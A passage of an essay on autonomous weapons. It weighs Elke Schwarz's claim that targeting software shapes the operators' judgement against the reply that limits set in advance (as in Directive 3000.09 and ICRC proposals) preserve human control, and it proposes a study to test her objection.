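Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that such rules can secure meaningful human control. In articles since 2018, she has argued that these systems shape the judgement that is meant to control them, so operators cannot judge independently of the machine. They have to keep up with a targeting system's pace and think in its categories, and its output seems more objective than their own impressions. On this view, more training on the system might even make the problem worse, and a display meant to reveal the system's influence would be another part of the system that shapes their judgement.

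The usual reply is that people can control some weapons without supervising each attack, by limiting beforehand where, when and against what they may be used. Directive 3000.09 does this by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else to stop or seek further input from an operator. The person who launches the torpedo makes the important judgement before the machine can influence it.

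Such limits work best when the target's status won't change. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to ordinary use before the strike. A directive that allowed an attack on the bus would be out of date once the soldiers got off.

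The reply answers Schwarz well for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea. It is much weaker for a district full of trucks if planners learn about the district from a system like Maven, because the software has then already influenced the people who set the limits. Setting the limits earlier doesn't restore the planners' independence.

Schwarz's objection rests mainly on argument so far, but researchers could test part of it. They could ask planners to write limits for the same terrain and threat before and after several months of using targeting software, and have a second group do the same without using it. If only the first group's limits loosened, without new evidence to justify the change, that would support her objection.
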